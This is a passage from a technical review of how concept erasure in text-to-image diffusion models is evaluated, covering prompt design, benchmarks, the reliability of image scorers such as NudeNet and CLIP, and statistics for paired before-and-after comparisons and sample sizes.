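UCE and ESD did better against the plain synonyms in *Fantastic Targets*, but the jetliner sentence makes three changes at once. It leaves out the word "airplane", names a sub-type, and adds a sky, where the model is likely to draw a plane, so the test can't show which change makes the erasure fail. To find out, a tester should make one change at a time and include scenes where the concept usually appears but the prompt doesn't mention it. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a road, which can make a model draw trees even after the text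 no longer refers to them.

#### Many prompts for each concept

Users' prompts vary much more than any list of five positives. For *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) had a language model write about 10,000 prompts for each concept. The model first listed attributes of the concept, such as "War" and "Bloodshed" for violence, and then wrote prompts that combined up to three of them. The benchmark covers 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artists' styles, ten pieces of intellectual property such as Mickey Mouse, and three kinds of unsafe content. Moon and colleagues left out everyday objects such as cars because they wanted concepts that someone might actually want to erase.

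One study compared seven erasure methods on six criteria: whether the concept is gone and the images still look good, whether images match their prompts, whether related concepts survive, whether the erasure holds in other languages, whether it resists attack, and how efficiently the method runs. Translations into five languages add 5,000 prompts per concept, and the attack adds 1,000 prompts optimised to bring the concept back, for a total of 16,000.

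No method was best on every measure. Receler, which adds a small trained module to the model, left the concept in the fewest pictures, 8.6% compared with 64.9% for the unedited model. But it also did worst at drawing the other things mentioned in the same prompt, including 49.7% of them compared with 56.4% for the unedited model. These figures are averages, and results differed widely between kinds of concept. UCE left celebrities recognisable in 0.1% of pictures and artists' styles in 36.3%. It hardly reduced unsafe content, which appeared in 60.3% of pictures compared with 64.7% for the unedited model.

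Some edits also worked less well on translated prompts. AC left celebrities in 2.2% of pictures from English prompts and 12.8% from translated ones. MACE cut unsafe content from 64.7% to 34.4% in English, but in the other languages the rate after the edit was 35.4%, slightly above the unedited model's 32.2%. The edited model's rates were similar in English and the other languages, so this failure is visible only in comparison with the unedited model, which produced much less unsafe content from translated prompts than from English ones.

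The unedited model's figure is also a check on the prompts, because a test can't show that an erasure works if the prompts never produced the concept. Many papers test unsafe content on I2P, a published collection of 4,703 prompts. Moon and colleagues found that their detector flagged only 33.9% of the unedited model's pictures from I2P, compared with 64.7% from their own prompts. Prompts that rarely elicit the concept make every erasure look better than it is and make good erasures harder to tell from bad ones.

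Results from the attack prompts belong in a separate total. They show whether a determined person can get the concept back, but they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user will run into it.

### Sub-types and compositions

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha et al., 2025) tested these two steps with a benchmark called SEE. The benchmark covers 79 kinds of object from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday photographs, sorted into 11 broad classes such as vehicles, animals and food. Its prompts describe each object with every combination of three sizes, three colours and three materials, and any attribute can be left out. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total.

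Erasing a concept is supposed to remove it and everything below it in this hierarchy. If "car" goes, so should "red car", and if "vehicle" goes, so should both. Everything else should stay. Saha and colleagues applied six erasure methods, mainly to Stable Diffusion 1.4, and generated four images per prompt from each model, or 20,224 images, using the same seeds before and after. These are the results with CLIP as the scorer (three vision-language models came within three points of it):

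| Model | Erased concepts still drawn | Preserved concepts still drawn | Attribute on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.7% | 92.2% | 35.0% |
| UCE | 30.0% | 66.9% | 52.1% |
| RECE | 23.1% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| MACE | 28.7% | 55.5% | 58.9% |
| SPM | 34.4% | 53.3% | 61.1% |
| ESD | 32.8% | 53.9% | 60.9% |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7% | 54.9% | 60.0% |

Even the best of the six methods left the erased concept in nearly a quarter of the pictures. Erasure worked well on the target and on prompts close to it, but became less reliable as prompts included more attributes. In the sample pictures, every method suppressed "bird" but still drew a red bird. The averages lean heavily towards the harder prompts, because 54 of the 64 for each object have two or three attributes and only one is the bare name. Few users write prompts as detailed as "a small red wooden car". For a model whose users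 mostly type short prompts, the first column is probably too pessimistic, and the scores for each number of attributes would be more useful than the average.

Saha and colleagues also tried erasing all 63 variants of an object along with its name. Erasing the variants one at a time removed the object much more thoroughly than erasing them all at once. But the variants then become part of the edit, so the benchmark's prompts measure efficacy on them. Testing generality would need new attributes, such as "striped" or "broken".

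#### When the parent goes and the children stay

The most lopsided results came from erasing a whole class and then prompting for its members. For example, edited models that no longer drew "food" still drew "a large pizza". After the methods erased "vehicle", prompts for cars, buses and their variants still produced vehicles in 92% to 95% of pictures, depending on the method, compared with 96% for the unedited model. In seven of the 11 classes, the share stayed above 80% for all six methods. It fell furthest for kitchen items and indoor objects, to around 60%.

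This seems to conflict with Xue and colleagues' finding that UCE cut synonyms and sub-types to 8%. The distance between the words probably explains the difference. Many sub-types of a specific object share its name, as "guide dog" does, while nothing in the word "bicycle" connects it with "vehicle". An edit made from the word "dog" would therefore affect guide dogs much more easily than an edit made from "vehicle" would affect bicycles.

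The surviving bicycles count as a failure only if the edit was meant to remove them. Somebody who types "vehicle" into an erasure tool presumably wants the bicycles gone too. But a tool that always applied a broad word to everything it covers would remove a lot that the user wanted to keep when they meant something narrower. The tester has to write down the intended scope, because the word alone doesn't specify it.

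#### Attributes that move to another object

Even when an edit removes an object, the rest of the picture can be wrong. Saha and colleagues tested this with prompts that name the erased object with an attribute, plus an object to be kept, such as a wooden bench and a bird. With "bench" erased, some models drew a wooden bird. These models often attach an adjective to the wrong noun, and even the unedited model gave the attribute to the second object in 35% of pictures. After erasure, the share rose to between 52% and 61%.

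Saha and colleagues treat this as a side effect of the erasure methods, and for a user it is, but it may not be a fault in how the methods change the weights. Once the bench is erased, the prompt still contains the word "wooden", and the bird is the only object left for it to describe. Giving the unedited model a prompt that keeps "wooden" but omits the bench would show how much of the rise comes from the missing noun alone.

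A prompt can also contradict the edit, and if the edit changes a default, the model should follow the prompt. If an edit makes dogs green by default, "a brown dog" should still produce a brown dog. The green dog entry in TIMED has no prompt like this, but Orgad and colleagues tested the equivalent for professions. After edits that pushed a profession towards men, prompts for "a female" member of it still produced women in 99.7% of pictures, compared with 100% before. When the edits pushed towards women, the share of men in pictures of a male member fell from 94% to 88.4%. After an edit to "physician" meant to even out the genders, "a pregnant doctor" still produced only women.

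### Inputs that should not change

In SEE, as in the tests on language models, edits did the most damage to concepts close to the edited one. After any of the methods erased "blue couch", the model could no longer draw a blue chair.

A list of neighbours drawn up by common sense will miss some. Moon and colleagues instead searched WordNet, a large dictionary database, for the 100 words that CLIP places closest to each erased concept, and generated ten pictures for each word. For Pikachu, the yellow cartoon character, the list included other characters, such as Mickey and Stitch, but also the less obvious "banana" and "lemon". The unedited model drew a recognisable banana eight times out of ten. With Pikachu erased, the count was six for UCE, four for MACE, two for ESD and one for Receler. With only ten pictures per method, the difference between eight and six could be chance, but the drop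 to one or two is clear.

Closeness in CLIP's embedding space therefore looks more useful for finding concepts an edit might damage than for deciding which words belong to a concept, where it did badly in the last section. It is still an incomplete guide, because *I-CARE* (Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas, 2026) found no similarity measure that predicted the damage well across all its tasks and methods. A sensible list would combine the closest words by embedding, the related words a person would think of, and a few words chosen at random.

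SEE and the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark have three methods in common, and both rank UCE first, MACE second and ESD third for preserving other concepts. The removal results differ: in SEE, MACE removed the most and ESD the least, while in the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark, ESD and MACE were about level and UCE was well behind. The two benchmarks use different concepts, prompts and scorers, so their agreement on preservation is some evidence that the preservation ranking reflects the methods. A removal ranking seems to depend much more on which concepts one erases and how one prompts for them.

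The list of neighbours also changes if the model has more than one edit. Suppose one edit makes pedestals wooden and another makes plinths wooden. "Pedestal" was a negative prompt for the plinth edit, but in a model with both edits it should change. Before testing many edits in one model, He and colleagues removed conflicts of this kind, which left 77 of the 104 entries. Interactions between edits can be severe. When Orgad and colleagues applied 82 edits together, with a stronger penalty, generality was 75% but specificity fell to 47%.

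For unrelated prompts, most testers use captions from MS-COCO, which are easy to obtain, varied, and can reveal general damage. Moon and colleagues used an automatic score of how well pictures match such captions, and measured 0.17 for the unedited model and −1.40 for models from which MACE had erased unsafe content. But captions about buses and kitchens seldom mention concepts closely related to the edited one. UCE averaged slightly higher than the unedited model on the same score, although it had damaged the output for related words.

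How the captions are divided among the edited models also matters. Orgad and colleagues split 30,000 captions across 104 edited models, so nearly every model generated images for only 289. The combined result describes how the method performs on average, and it would barely have changed if one edit had ruined its model.

### Does every concept need many prompts?

Using ten wordings for every concept takes ten times as much compute as using one, and a small experiment by Benitez Pereira and colleagues suggests that it isn't always worthwhile. They took ten scenes, including a football field, several sports courts, a rainforest and a pharmacy. They erased each in turn with a method called SPARE and measured how much worse the model became at generating the other nine. They did this once with a single prompt per scene and once with ten, which described the scene in different conditions, such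 as at night, in heavy rain, from the air, empty or full of people. They used four seeds per prompt.

The pattern of damage across scenes was nearly the same with one prompt as with ten, and the amounts were similar. This is weak evidence, with only ten scenes, one erasure method and no significance test, but it suggests that one plain prompt per neighbour may be enough to show which neighbours an edit has harmed.

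That result need not conflict with SEE, where adding a colour to the prompt could bring an erased bird back, because the two experiments varied different things. Saha and colleagues varied the descriptions of the concept that was meant to disappear, and so measured how far the edit reached. Benitez Pereira and colleagues measured damage to concepts that were meant to stay, and all ten of their prompts named the scene, changing only the weather, the viewpoint or the crowd. Their rules also forbid one concept in the set from containing another, so they tested nothing like asking for a bicycle after erasing "vehicle".

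If the result holds up, a tester with a fixed number of pictures should divide them unevenly. For the concept being edited, most should test different ways of asking for it. For the concepts to be kept, testing many neighbours with one plain prompt each would be better than testing a few with ten prompts each.

Benitez Pereira and colleagues erased the football field by replacing it with the moon, and moons then turned up in pictures of basketball courts as well. The one exception among the ten prompts was for a crowded court full of people, which produced normal, crowded sports venues. The suggested reason is that a moon can't be crowded. This is a single case, but a tester who had used only that prompt would have missed the damage to basketball courts.

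## How are the images scored, and can the scores be trusted?

Every percentage in the last section depends on a scorer that judged whether each picture contained the concept, and different scorers can give very different results for the same model. In *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, Kim, Cha and colleagues (2026) ran an unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 on prompts that tend to produce nudity. ImageGuard, a detector built on a vision-language model, found nudity in 51.0% of the images, while NudeNet, the detector usually used in papers on erasing nudity, found it in 29.7%. Without knowing which detector to trust, we can't tell how often the model draws nudity or how much of it an edit removed.

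### How each scorer reaches a verdict

CLIP has one encoder for pictures and another for text, and both output vectors in the same space. A tester can use it as a classifier without any further training (a "zero-shot" classifier) by writing a list of labels $t_1, \dots, t_K$ and choosing the one closest to the picture:

$$\hat{k}(x) = \arg\max_k \cos\big(f(x),\, g(t_k)\big),$$

where $f$ is the picture encoder and $g$ the text encoder. The concept counts as present if its label comes out on top. Some label always does, even when none of them fits, so the result depends on the list as well as the picture. If the only labels are "a dog" and "a green dog", a picture of grey fog has to count as one or the other.

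*Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) used a similar model, with the names of 1,119 artists as labels, to check whether an artist's style had survived erasure. With so many labels, the model may match a picture that still looks a lot like a Van Gogh to an imitator's name, and the erasure then counts as a success. If the only alternative were "a photograph", the same picture would probably count as a Van Gogh. Chatthee and colleagues confirmed that the model was over 99% accurate on the artists they chose, presumably on pictures with the style intact. Half-erased styles are harder to classify, and an edited model is likely to produce a lot of them.

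An ImageNet classifier such as ResNet-50 is trained on photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and gives each new picture a score for every category. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) uses one to detect churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a freshwater fish), and counts the object as present only if its category scores highest. This top-1 rule can miss an object that shares the picture with something more prominent, such as a tench held by an angler. The classifier detected no tench in 32% of the unedited model's pictures, but some of those pictures may contain one.

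For artists' styles, Li and colleagues use a different classifier and a top-10 rule, under which a picture counts as a Van Gogh even if nine other artists match it better. Every picture the unedited model generated from the Van Gogh prompts counted as a Van Gogh by that rule. A top-10 rule makes the same erasure look weaker than a top-1 rule would, because the style counts as gone only if its label falls out of the first ten places. Yet each method's average combines the rates for tench and Van Gogh.

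Detectors such as NudeNet mark regions of a picture and give each one a label, usually a body part, with a confidence between 0 and 1. The tester decides which labels count as nudity and how much confidence to require. Li and colleagues count nine labels, including feet, armpits, bellies and male chests, at a confidence above 0.45. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses the same nine with a threshold of 0.6, so it will miss more nudity and raise fewer false alarms. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) leaves out feet, armpits, bellies and male chests. An edit that put every nude figure into a swimsuit could therefore be judged to have removed almost no nudity under the first two rules and almost all of it under the third.

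Vision-language models take a picture and a question and reply in words. Chatthee and colleagues use one called LLaVA to detect cartoon characters and branded products, asking "Does this image contain {object}? Answer Yes or No." The question can name anything, so this method works for concepts that no fixed classifier covers. But a yes-or-no answer can't record partial removal, such as when a side arm is left over from a pair of glasses, and the answer may depend on the question's wording.

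The score also depends on how the tester counts ties. In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, pick the safer picture in each of 672 pairs. It was right 41.8% of the time when ties counted as mistakes and 94.7% when they were left out.

Human raters are the usual reference for other scoring methods, though they are slow and don't always agree. Kil and colleagues had 20 people judge 400 pictures across eight concepts and compared their judgments with Qwen's. Agreement was 93.0% for sexual content but only 70.0% for harassment, which often depends on what a viewer thinks is going on between the people shown. The overall figure, 82.6%, covers 328 of the 400 pictures. If the other 72 were those that divided the human raters, agreement on the full set would be lower.

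A model can also pick the same winner as people but put it much further ahead. Kim and colleagues asked human raters which of four erasure methods had best removed the concept while keeping the rest of the picture. The raters chose Kim and colleagues' own method 49.2% of the time, while GPT-5.2, given the same task, chose it 74.0% of the time.

### False alarms and ruined pictures

Several recent papers add a second check rather than rely on a detector alone. *VisualErase* (2026) erases nudity from a model, then tests the edit with inputs designed to make the model produce nudity again. In one of these tests, the detector NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 pictures. A second check, made without information about which model or attack had produced each picture, found no recognisable explicit anatomy. The things that set off NudeNet included censor-like blur, clothed people, abstract textures, suits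 of armour and puppets.

Some of the false alarms are male torsos. They count as mistakes only because the second check doesn't class them as nudity; many would be correct detections under Li and colleagues' nine labels. The check is also designed to favour precision, so it may have missed some borderline pictures. Even so, a 30.5% success rate for the attack is far too high if most of those successes are pictures of armour and puppets.

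*CGCE* (2025) objects that NudeNet's fixed labels and thresholds may not match what people consider unsafe, so it also scores the pictures with GPT-4o mini. Its method had the lowest rate of unsafe pictures on four of five sets of prompts, and it concludes from this that its success isn't an artefact of NudeNet. That conclusion is fair for how the methods rank, but two scorers can rank them the same way and both be wrong about how much nudity is left.

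Detectors make a different kind of mistake when an edit wrecks the picture. A patch of coloured noise contains no nudity, so NudeNet passes it. Kil and colleagues therefore have Qwen choose between four labels: safe, partial, full and not relevant. For nudity, "not relevant" means that the picture no longer shows a recognisable person. These are some of their results on 79 prompts designed to get around nudity filters:

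| Model | Full nudity | Not relevant | Safe or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.6% | 3.8% | 45.6% |
| UCE | 49.4% | 3.8% | 46.8% |
| RECE | 0.0% | 45.6% | 54.4% |
| Kil and colleagues' method | 2.5% | 1.3% | 96.2% |

RECE, which builds on UCE, looks perfect on the first column alone, but nearly half of its pictures had lost the person along with the nudity. Kil and colleagues designed the extra label, and their method ranks first only when that label counts against RECE. This is only a weak reason to suspect them of picking a favourable measure, since a user who asks for a portrait and gets noise would not call the edit a success.

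The "not relevant" label is also ambiguous. In a follow-up experiment, Kil and colleagues looked at all of their own pictures that had received it and found coherent pictures that had drifted from the requested scene, with no noise or collapse. Qwen also gave the label to 35.0% of the pictures that an unedited FLUX produced for prompts about illegal activity, so this rate, like any other, needs a baseline.

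Li and colleagues found a more extreme case in SAeUron, an erasure method that works on the model's activations. It had an erasure rate of 100% for all six concepts they tested. On ordinary captions unrelated to those concepts, its average CLIPScore (100 times the cosine similarity between picture and caption) was 14.07, compared with 25.75 for the unedited model. A drop that large suggests that the pictures barely matched their captions. It may partly reflect how Li and colleagues set up the method, but a detector that checked only for the erased concepts would still have given SAeUron a perfect score.

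### Four scorers that agreed

Saha and colleagues scored the pictures in SEE, their benchmark of everyday objects, in four ways. CLIP chose between the concepts as labels, and three vision-language models (Qwen2.5-VL, BLIP and Florence-2) answered questions of the form "Is there a car in the image?" For UCE, the share of pictures that still showed an erased concept was 30.0% by CLIP, 28.7% by Qwen, 29.4% by BLIP and 30.1% by Florence. The four scores differed by at most 2.9 points for any of the six methods. The methods ranked in the same order on all four, both for removing concepts and for preserving them.

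This is good evidence against some kinds of error. Choosing from a list and answering a question are different procedures, so the results probably don't depend on CLIP having to pick a label. But these are averages, and scorers with equal averages can disagree about individual pictures. If two scorers each find the concept in 30% of pictures but never in the same ones, they disagree about 60% of the set. A tester has to compare the verdicts picture by picture to detect this.

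The scorers could also share a mistake. Suppose a quarter of the edited model's pictures show a badly bent bench that any person would recognise but all four scorers miss. The scorers would then agree closely on a figure 25 points too low. Such a mistake is plausible because all these models learned largely from pictures of intact objects. Agreement is also easier on SEE than elsewhere, because Saha and colleagues restricted it to objects and attributes that recognition models can detect. The 21-point gap between ImageGuard and NudeNet shows how much scorers can differ when the concept has no clear boundary.

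### Correcting for the scorer's errors

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on how often an edited model will draw an erased concept. The proof assumes an indicator that equals 1 if and only if the concept is in the picture, but real scorers sometimes miss a concept that is present or report one that is absent. A scorer's sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of pictures with the concept that it marks as having it, and its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of pictures without the concept that it marks as lacking it. Scorer specificity is unrelated to the specificity of an edit, which is how well the edit leaves neighbouring concepts intact.

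If the true prevalence is $\pi$, the scorer marks a share $q$ of the pictures, made up of correct detections and false alarms:

$$q = \pi\, Se + (1 - \pi)(1 - Sp).$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It fails when $Se + Sp = 1$, because the scorer then reports the concept equally often in pictures with and without it.

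If a scorer with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity detects an erased concept in 8% of the edited model's pictures, the true prevalence is $(0.08 + 0.95 - 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 - 1) = 0.03/0.85$, or about 3.5%. More than half of the detections are then false alarms. If the edited model distorts its pictures, so that the scorer recognises the concept in only 60% of those that still contain it, the same detection rate corresponds to a true prevalence of $0.03/0.55$, or about 5.5%.

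Out of 10,000 pictures, the two cases look like this:

| | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Marked, and the concept is there | 318 | 327 |
| Marked, but the concept isn't there | 482 | 473 |
| Not marked, but the concept is there | 35 | 218 |

Checking all 800 marked pictures by hand would give almost the same result in both cases. The cases differ in the 9,200 pictures that the scorer passed, which most people have no reason to look at. A random sample of 500 of those would contain about two missed examples in the first case and about twelve in the second.

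Comparing the edited model with the original removes some of the error, but only if the scorer has the same sensitivity and specificity on both. Then the false alarms cancel, and the observed change is the true change multiplied by $Se + Sp - 1$. With the first scorer above, a measured fall from 73% to 8%, or 65 points, corresponds to a true fall from 80% to 3.5%, or about 76 points. If either sensitivity or specificity differs between the two models, no single factor will correct the comparison.

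A scorer's specificity can vary a lot. NudeNet flagged 30.5% of the 118 pictures in *VisualErase* as showing nudity, but a second check found none in any of them. If the second check was right, NudeNet's specificity on these pictures was only 69%. Someone who assumed a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of 90% would correct the 30.5% to 30.0% and conclude that nearly a third of the pictures showed nudity.

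The error rates therefore have to come from hand-labelling pictures from both models. The tester mixes the two sets, hides which model made each picture, and gives the raters a written definition that settles cases such as male torsos and stray side arms. A random draw from a well-erased model will contain very few examples of the concept, so it is better to label some pictures that the scorer flagged and some that it did not. Weighting the rate found in each group by that group's share of the full set then gives the prevalence directly.

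An overall agreement rate, like the 82.6% that Kil and colleagues report, can't replace these labels because it combines misses with false alarms. They also break the rate down by concept rather than by model, so it doesn't show whether Qwen is as accurate on images from edited models as on those from the original.

False alarms matter even more when a test counts the best of several attempts. In their attack on erased models, Li and colleagues generated 30 pictures per prompt and, where possible, selected one in which the detector found the concept. If the detector wrongly found the concept in 5% of pictures without it, and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm for 79% of prompts even if the model never drew the concept. The 30 pictures are related, so the real figure would probably be lower, but still well above 5%. Li and colleagues recognise that fooling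 the detector can inflate the success rate, and also check how well the selected pictures match their prompts.

### When the scorer helped to make the edit

A scorer that is accurate on most pictures can still mislead if it was also used to make the edit. Kim and colleagues generated nude pictures for their training set, kept only those in which ImageGuard detected nudity, and then used ImageGuard as their main scorer. Any kind of nudity that ImageGuard tends to miss would be rare in the training pictures, so the edit might not remove it, and ImageGuard would also miss it in the results.

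Kim and colleagues also report results from NudeNet, which was not used in the filtering. The nudity rate fell from 51.0% to 2.7% according to ImageGuard and from 29.7% to 1.3% according to NudeNet, a reduction of about 95% in both cases. Their result therefore doesn't appear to be circular, unless the two detectors miss the same things. The choice of detector did change how other methods ranked. RECE left less nudity than ESD according to ImageGuard (6.3% against 8.0%) but more according to NudeNet (4.7% against 3.0%).

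Using the scorer to choose the test prompts causes a related problem. Li and colleagues kept only prompts for which the detector found the concept in all five trial pictures from the unedited model. Some prompts will have passed by luck, and these will score lower in the next run even if nobody edits the model. This may partly explain why the detector found tench in every trial picture but in only 68% of the unedited model's pictures in the main test. Li and colleagues report the 68%, which is the right baseline. If the trial's 100% were the baseline, an edit that had no effect would appear to remove about a third of the tench.

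A scorer can also share a component with the model. *Beyond Text Prompts* checks whether erased objects remain using CLIP ViT-L/14, which also supplies Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. If that encoder represents a sub-type poorly, an edit may fail to erase the sub-type, and the scorer may miss the images where it remains. A classifier trained separately on labelled photographs is less likely to have the same weakness.

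The scorer and the edited model overlap most when the edit changes CLIP itself. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) fine-tunes the first block of the CLIP text encoder so that a phrase such as "Van Gogh" ends up near a random vector or near "painting". Any CLIP-based score for such a model has to use a separate copy of CLIP with the original weights. If a tester used the edited encoder instead, the scorer would compare each picture with the new vector for "Van Gogh", and the score could indicate successful erasure even if the picture was still plainly in Van Gogh's style.

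## How should before and after be compared, and how many samples are needed?

Even with a perfect scorer, a tester sees only a few hundred of the pictures a model could produce, and a different few hundred would give a somewhat different prevalence. The size of this sampling error depends on the number of pictures sampled and how the tester spreads them over prompts and seeds.

### Pairing the pictures

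Paired samples use the same prompts and seeds before and after the edit, so that differences between prompts or seeds aren't mistaken for the effect of the edit. Some prompts are hard for the original model, and some seeds start from noise that leads to awkward compositions.

This works only if everything else stays fixed too, including the number of denoising steps, the picture size and the guidance scale (how strongly the model follows the prompt). Batch size can also matter, because many programs draw the noise for a whole batch at once. An easy check is to run the unedited model through both the "before" and "after" scripts. The two sets of pictures should match apart from rounding.

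Suppose a tester erases a concept and runs both models on 200 prompts, with one seed for each:

| | Present after | Absent after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present before | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| Absent before | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

Prevalence falls from 80% to 22%, or by 58 points. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, asks whether chance could explain a fall like this. It ignores the 76 pairs in which nothing changed. If the edit had no effect on prevalence, the other 124 pairs should split about evenly between gaining the concept and losing it. With $b = 120$ losses and $c = 4$ gains, the test statistic is

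$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{116^2}{124} \approx 108.5 .$$

Without a real effect, it would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance is not a serious explanation here. (When fewer than about 25 pairs change, it is better to work out directly how often that many coin tosses would split so unevenly.)

For an edit this strong, the size of the effect is more interesting than whether there is one. Score each pair −1 if it lost the concept, +1 if it gained it and 0 otherwise. The average is −0.58, and its standard error is

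$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]} = \sqrt{\frac{0.62 - 0.3364}{200}} \approx 0.038 .$$

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 7.4 points, so the true fall is probably between 51 and 65 points.

Treating the two sets of pictures as unrelated would have given a margin of 8.0 points, so pairing barely helped. A thorough erasure removes the concept from easy and hard prompts alike, which makes the "before" picture a poor predictor of the "after" picture.

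Pairing helps much more with concepts that the edit should preserve. Suppose the tester also runs 200 prompts for neighbouring concepts. The concept is present in both pictures for 170 prompts, only before the edit for 12, only after it for 2, and in neither for 16. Prevalence has fallen from 91% to 86%. The paired margin of error is 3.6 points, so the 5-point fall is probably real. The unpaired margin is 6.2 points, so an unpaired comparison could not rule out chance. It would need three times as many pictures to match the paired precision.

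The difference comes from the covariance between the two models' scores:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A - B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, B).$$

Pairing also reduces variance when evaluating language models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this reduction "free", because even unrelated models tend to score low on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that the paired variance can fall to zero if the two scores are perfectly correlated. An edited image model is usually far closer to its original than two unrelated language models are to each other, so pairing should greatly reduce the variance on prompts the edit leaves alone.

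These formulas also give a sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of size $\delta$ at the 5% level, a tester needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2}$$

pairs, where $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the pair scores. For the neighbouring concepts above, detecting a fall of 5 points takes about 210 prompts with pairing and 630 without. Detecting a fall of 2 points, with the same share of pairs changing, takes almost 1,400. A Python library for language-model evaluations, *evalci* (2026), does this kind of calculation and can simulate cases where two models share the same hard items.

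### What happened when the seeds didn't match

Benitez Pereira and colleagues meant to use paired samples in I-CARE, their study of how erasing one concept damages others. They erased each of 100 people, 100 dog breeds and 100 scenes with three methods, producing 900 edited models and 360,000 pictures. After generating the pictures of people and scenes, they noticed that the two pictures in each pair had different seeds. Because of the computing required, they corrected this only for the dog breeds.

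They say the mistake made their measures noisier, especially root mean squared error (RMSE), which compares pictures pixel by pixel, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares their local structure. For a measure that averages each set separately, such as the change in CLIP score, the mistake adds only noise, so the expected result stays the same and more pictures would make up for the lost precision.

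Mismatched seeds seem to cause a worse problem than noise for RMSE and SSIM. Two pictures of Tony Blair from different seeds will differ in pose and background even if the model is unchanged, so both measures would show a large change for an edit that did nothing. Generating more pictures would not fix this.

This casts doubt on at least one of their results. Pictures of more famous people changed more, as measured by SSIM, when the methods erased somebody else. But the pictures of people were among those with mismatched seeds, so the pattern might only mean that pictures of famous people vary more from seed to seed. Benitez Pereira and colleagues mention variety of pose as a possible explanation for differences like this. They also remark, in a caption about erasing Tony Blair, that the layout of the pictures changed a lot even though the seed was the same. But according to their own account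 of the mistake, the seeds were different, which would change the layout even without an edit.

### Twenty seeds are not twenty prompts

The 200 prompts above had one seed each. Testers often generate several pictures per prompt instead, but those pictures are not independent, because the prompt's wording can make the edit easier or harder for all of them.

Two erasures, each tested on 50 prompts with 20 seeds per prompt, might both leave the concept in 18% of their 1,000 pictures.

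| | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the concept appears | 18% for every prompt | 100% for 9 prompts, 0% for 41 |
| Prevalence after the edit | 18% | 18% |
| 95% margin | ±2.4 points | ±10.6 points |

Edit A's success rate is the same for every prompt, so all 1,000 images count as independent samples and the margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.18 \times 0.82/1000}$. With edit B, all 20 seeds for a prompt give the same result, so 19 of them add no information. The effective sample size is therefore the number of prompts, 50, and the margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.18 \times 0.82/50}$.

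The wide margin for B applies to a claim about other prompts of the same kind. The tester knows B's prevalence among the 50 tested prompts almost exactly. Most claims that an edit generalises are about prompts outside the test, so the wide margin is usually the right one.

Real edits fall somewhere between A and B. Let $p_j$ be the chance that the concept appears for prompt $j$, and $\pi$ the average over prompts. The intraclass correlation

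$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_j)}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

is 0 for edit A and 1 for edit B. With $J$ prompts and $m$ seeds for each, the squared standard error of the average is

$$SE^2 = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{Jm}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big].$$

The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. It comes from counting pairs of pictures, since each picture shares its prompt with $m - 1$ others and has correlation $\rho$ with each of them. For edit B it equals 20, so 1,000 pictures give only as much precision as 50 independent ones.

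At $\rho = 0.3$, which is only an illustration, a budget of 1,000 pictures buys very different precision depending on how the tester divides it:

| Prompts | Seeds per prompt | Design effect | 95% margin at 18% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | ±2.4 points |
| 250 | 4 | 1.9 | ±3.3 points |
| 50 | 20 | 6.7 | ±6.2 points |
| 10 | 100 | 30.7 | ±13.2 points |

Adding seeds soon stops helping. With 50 prompts, even unlimited seeds would leave a margin of 5.8 points.

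One seed per prompt is therefore the best use of the budget for estimating the average alone, but it can't tell edit A from edit B, because both would show the concept for about 18% of the prompts. Two seeds per prompt are enough to start telling them apart, because one picture shows the concept and the other doesn't for 29.5% of prompts in edit A ($2 \times 0.18 \times 0.82$) and for none in edit B. In general, this share is $2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\rho)$, which gives an estimate of $\rho$. About four seeds on as many prompts as the tester can write seems a reasonable compromise.

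It also helps to give each prompt its own seeds, shared only between the original and edited models. The starting noise influences a picture's layout, so reusing the same few seeds for every prompt could also cluster the results by seed.

#### Computing the error without the formula

The design effect assumes that the correlation between pictures from the same prompt is equal across prompts. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) discusses the same assumption for questions that share a reading passage, where a single correlation is only an approximation because some passages have nearly redundant questions and others don't. Computing the variance directly from the clustered data avoids this assumption.

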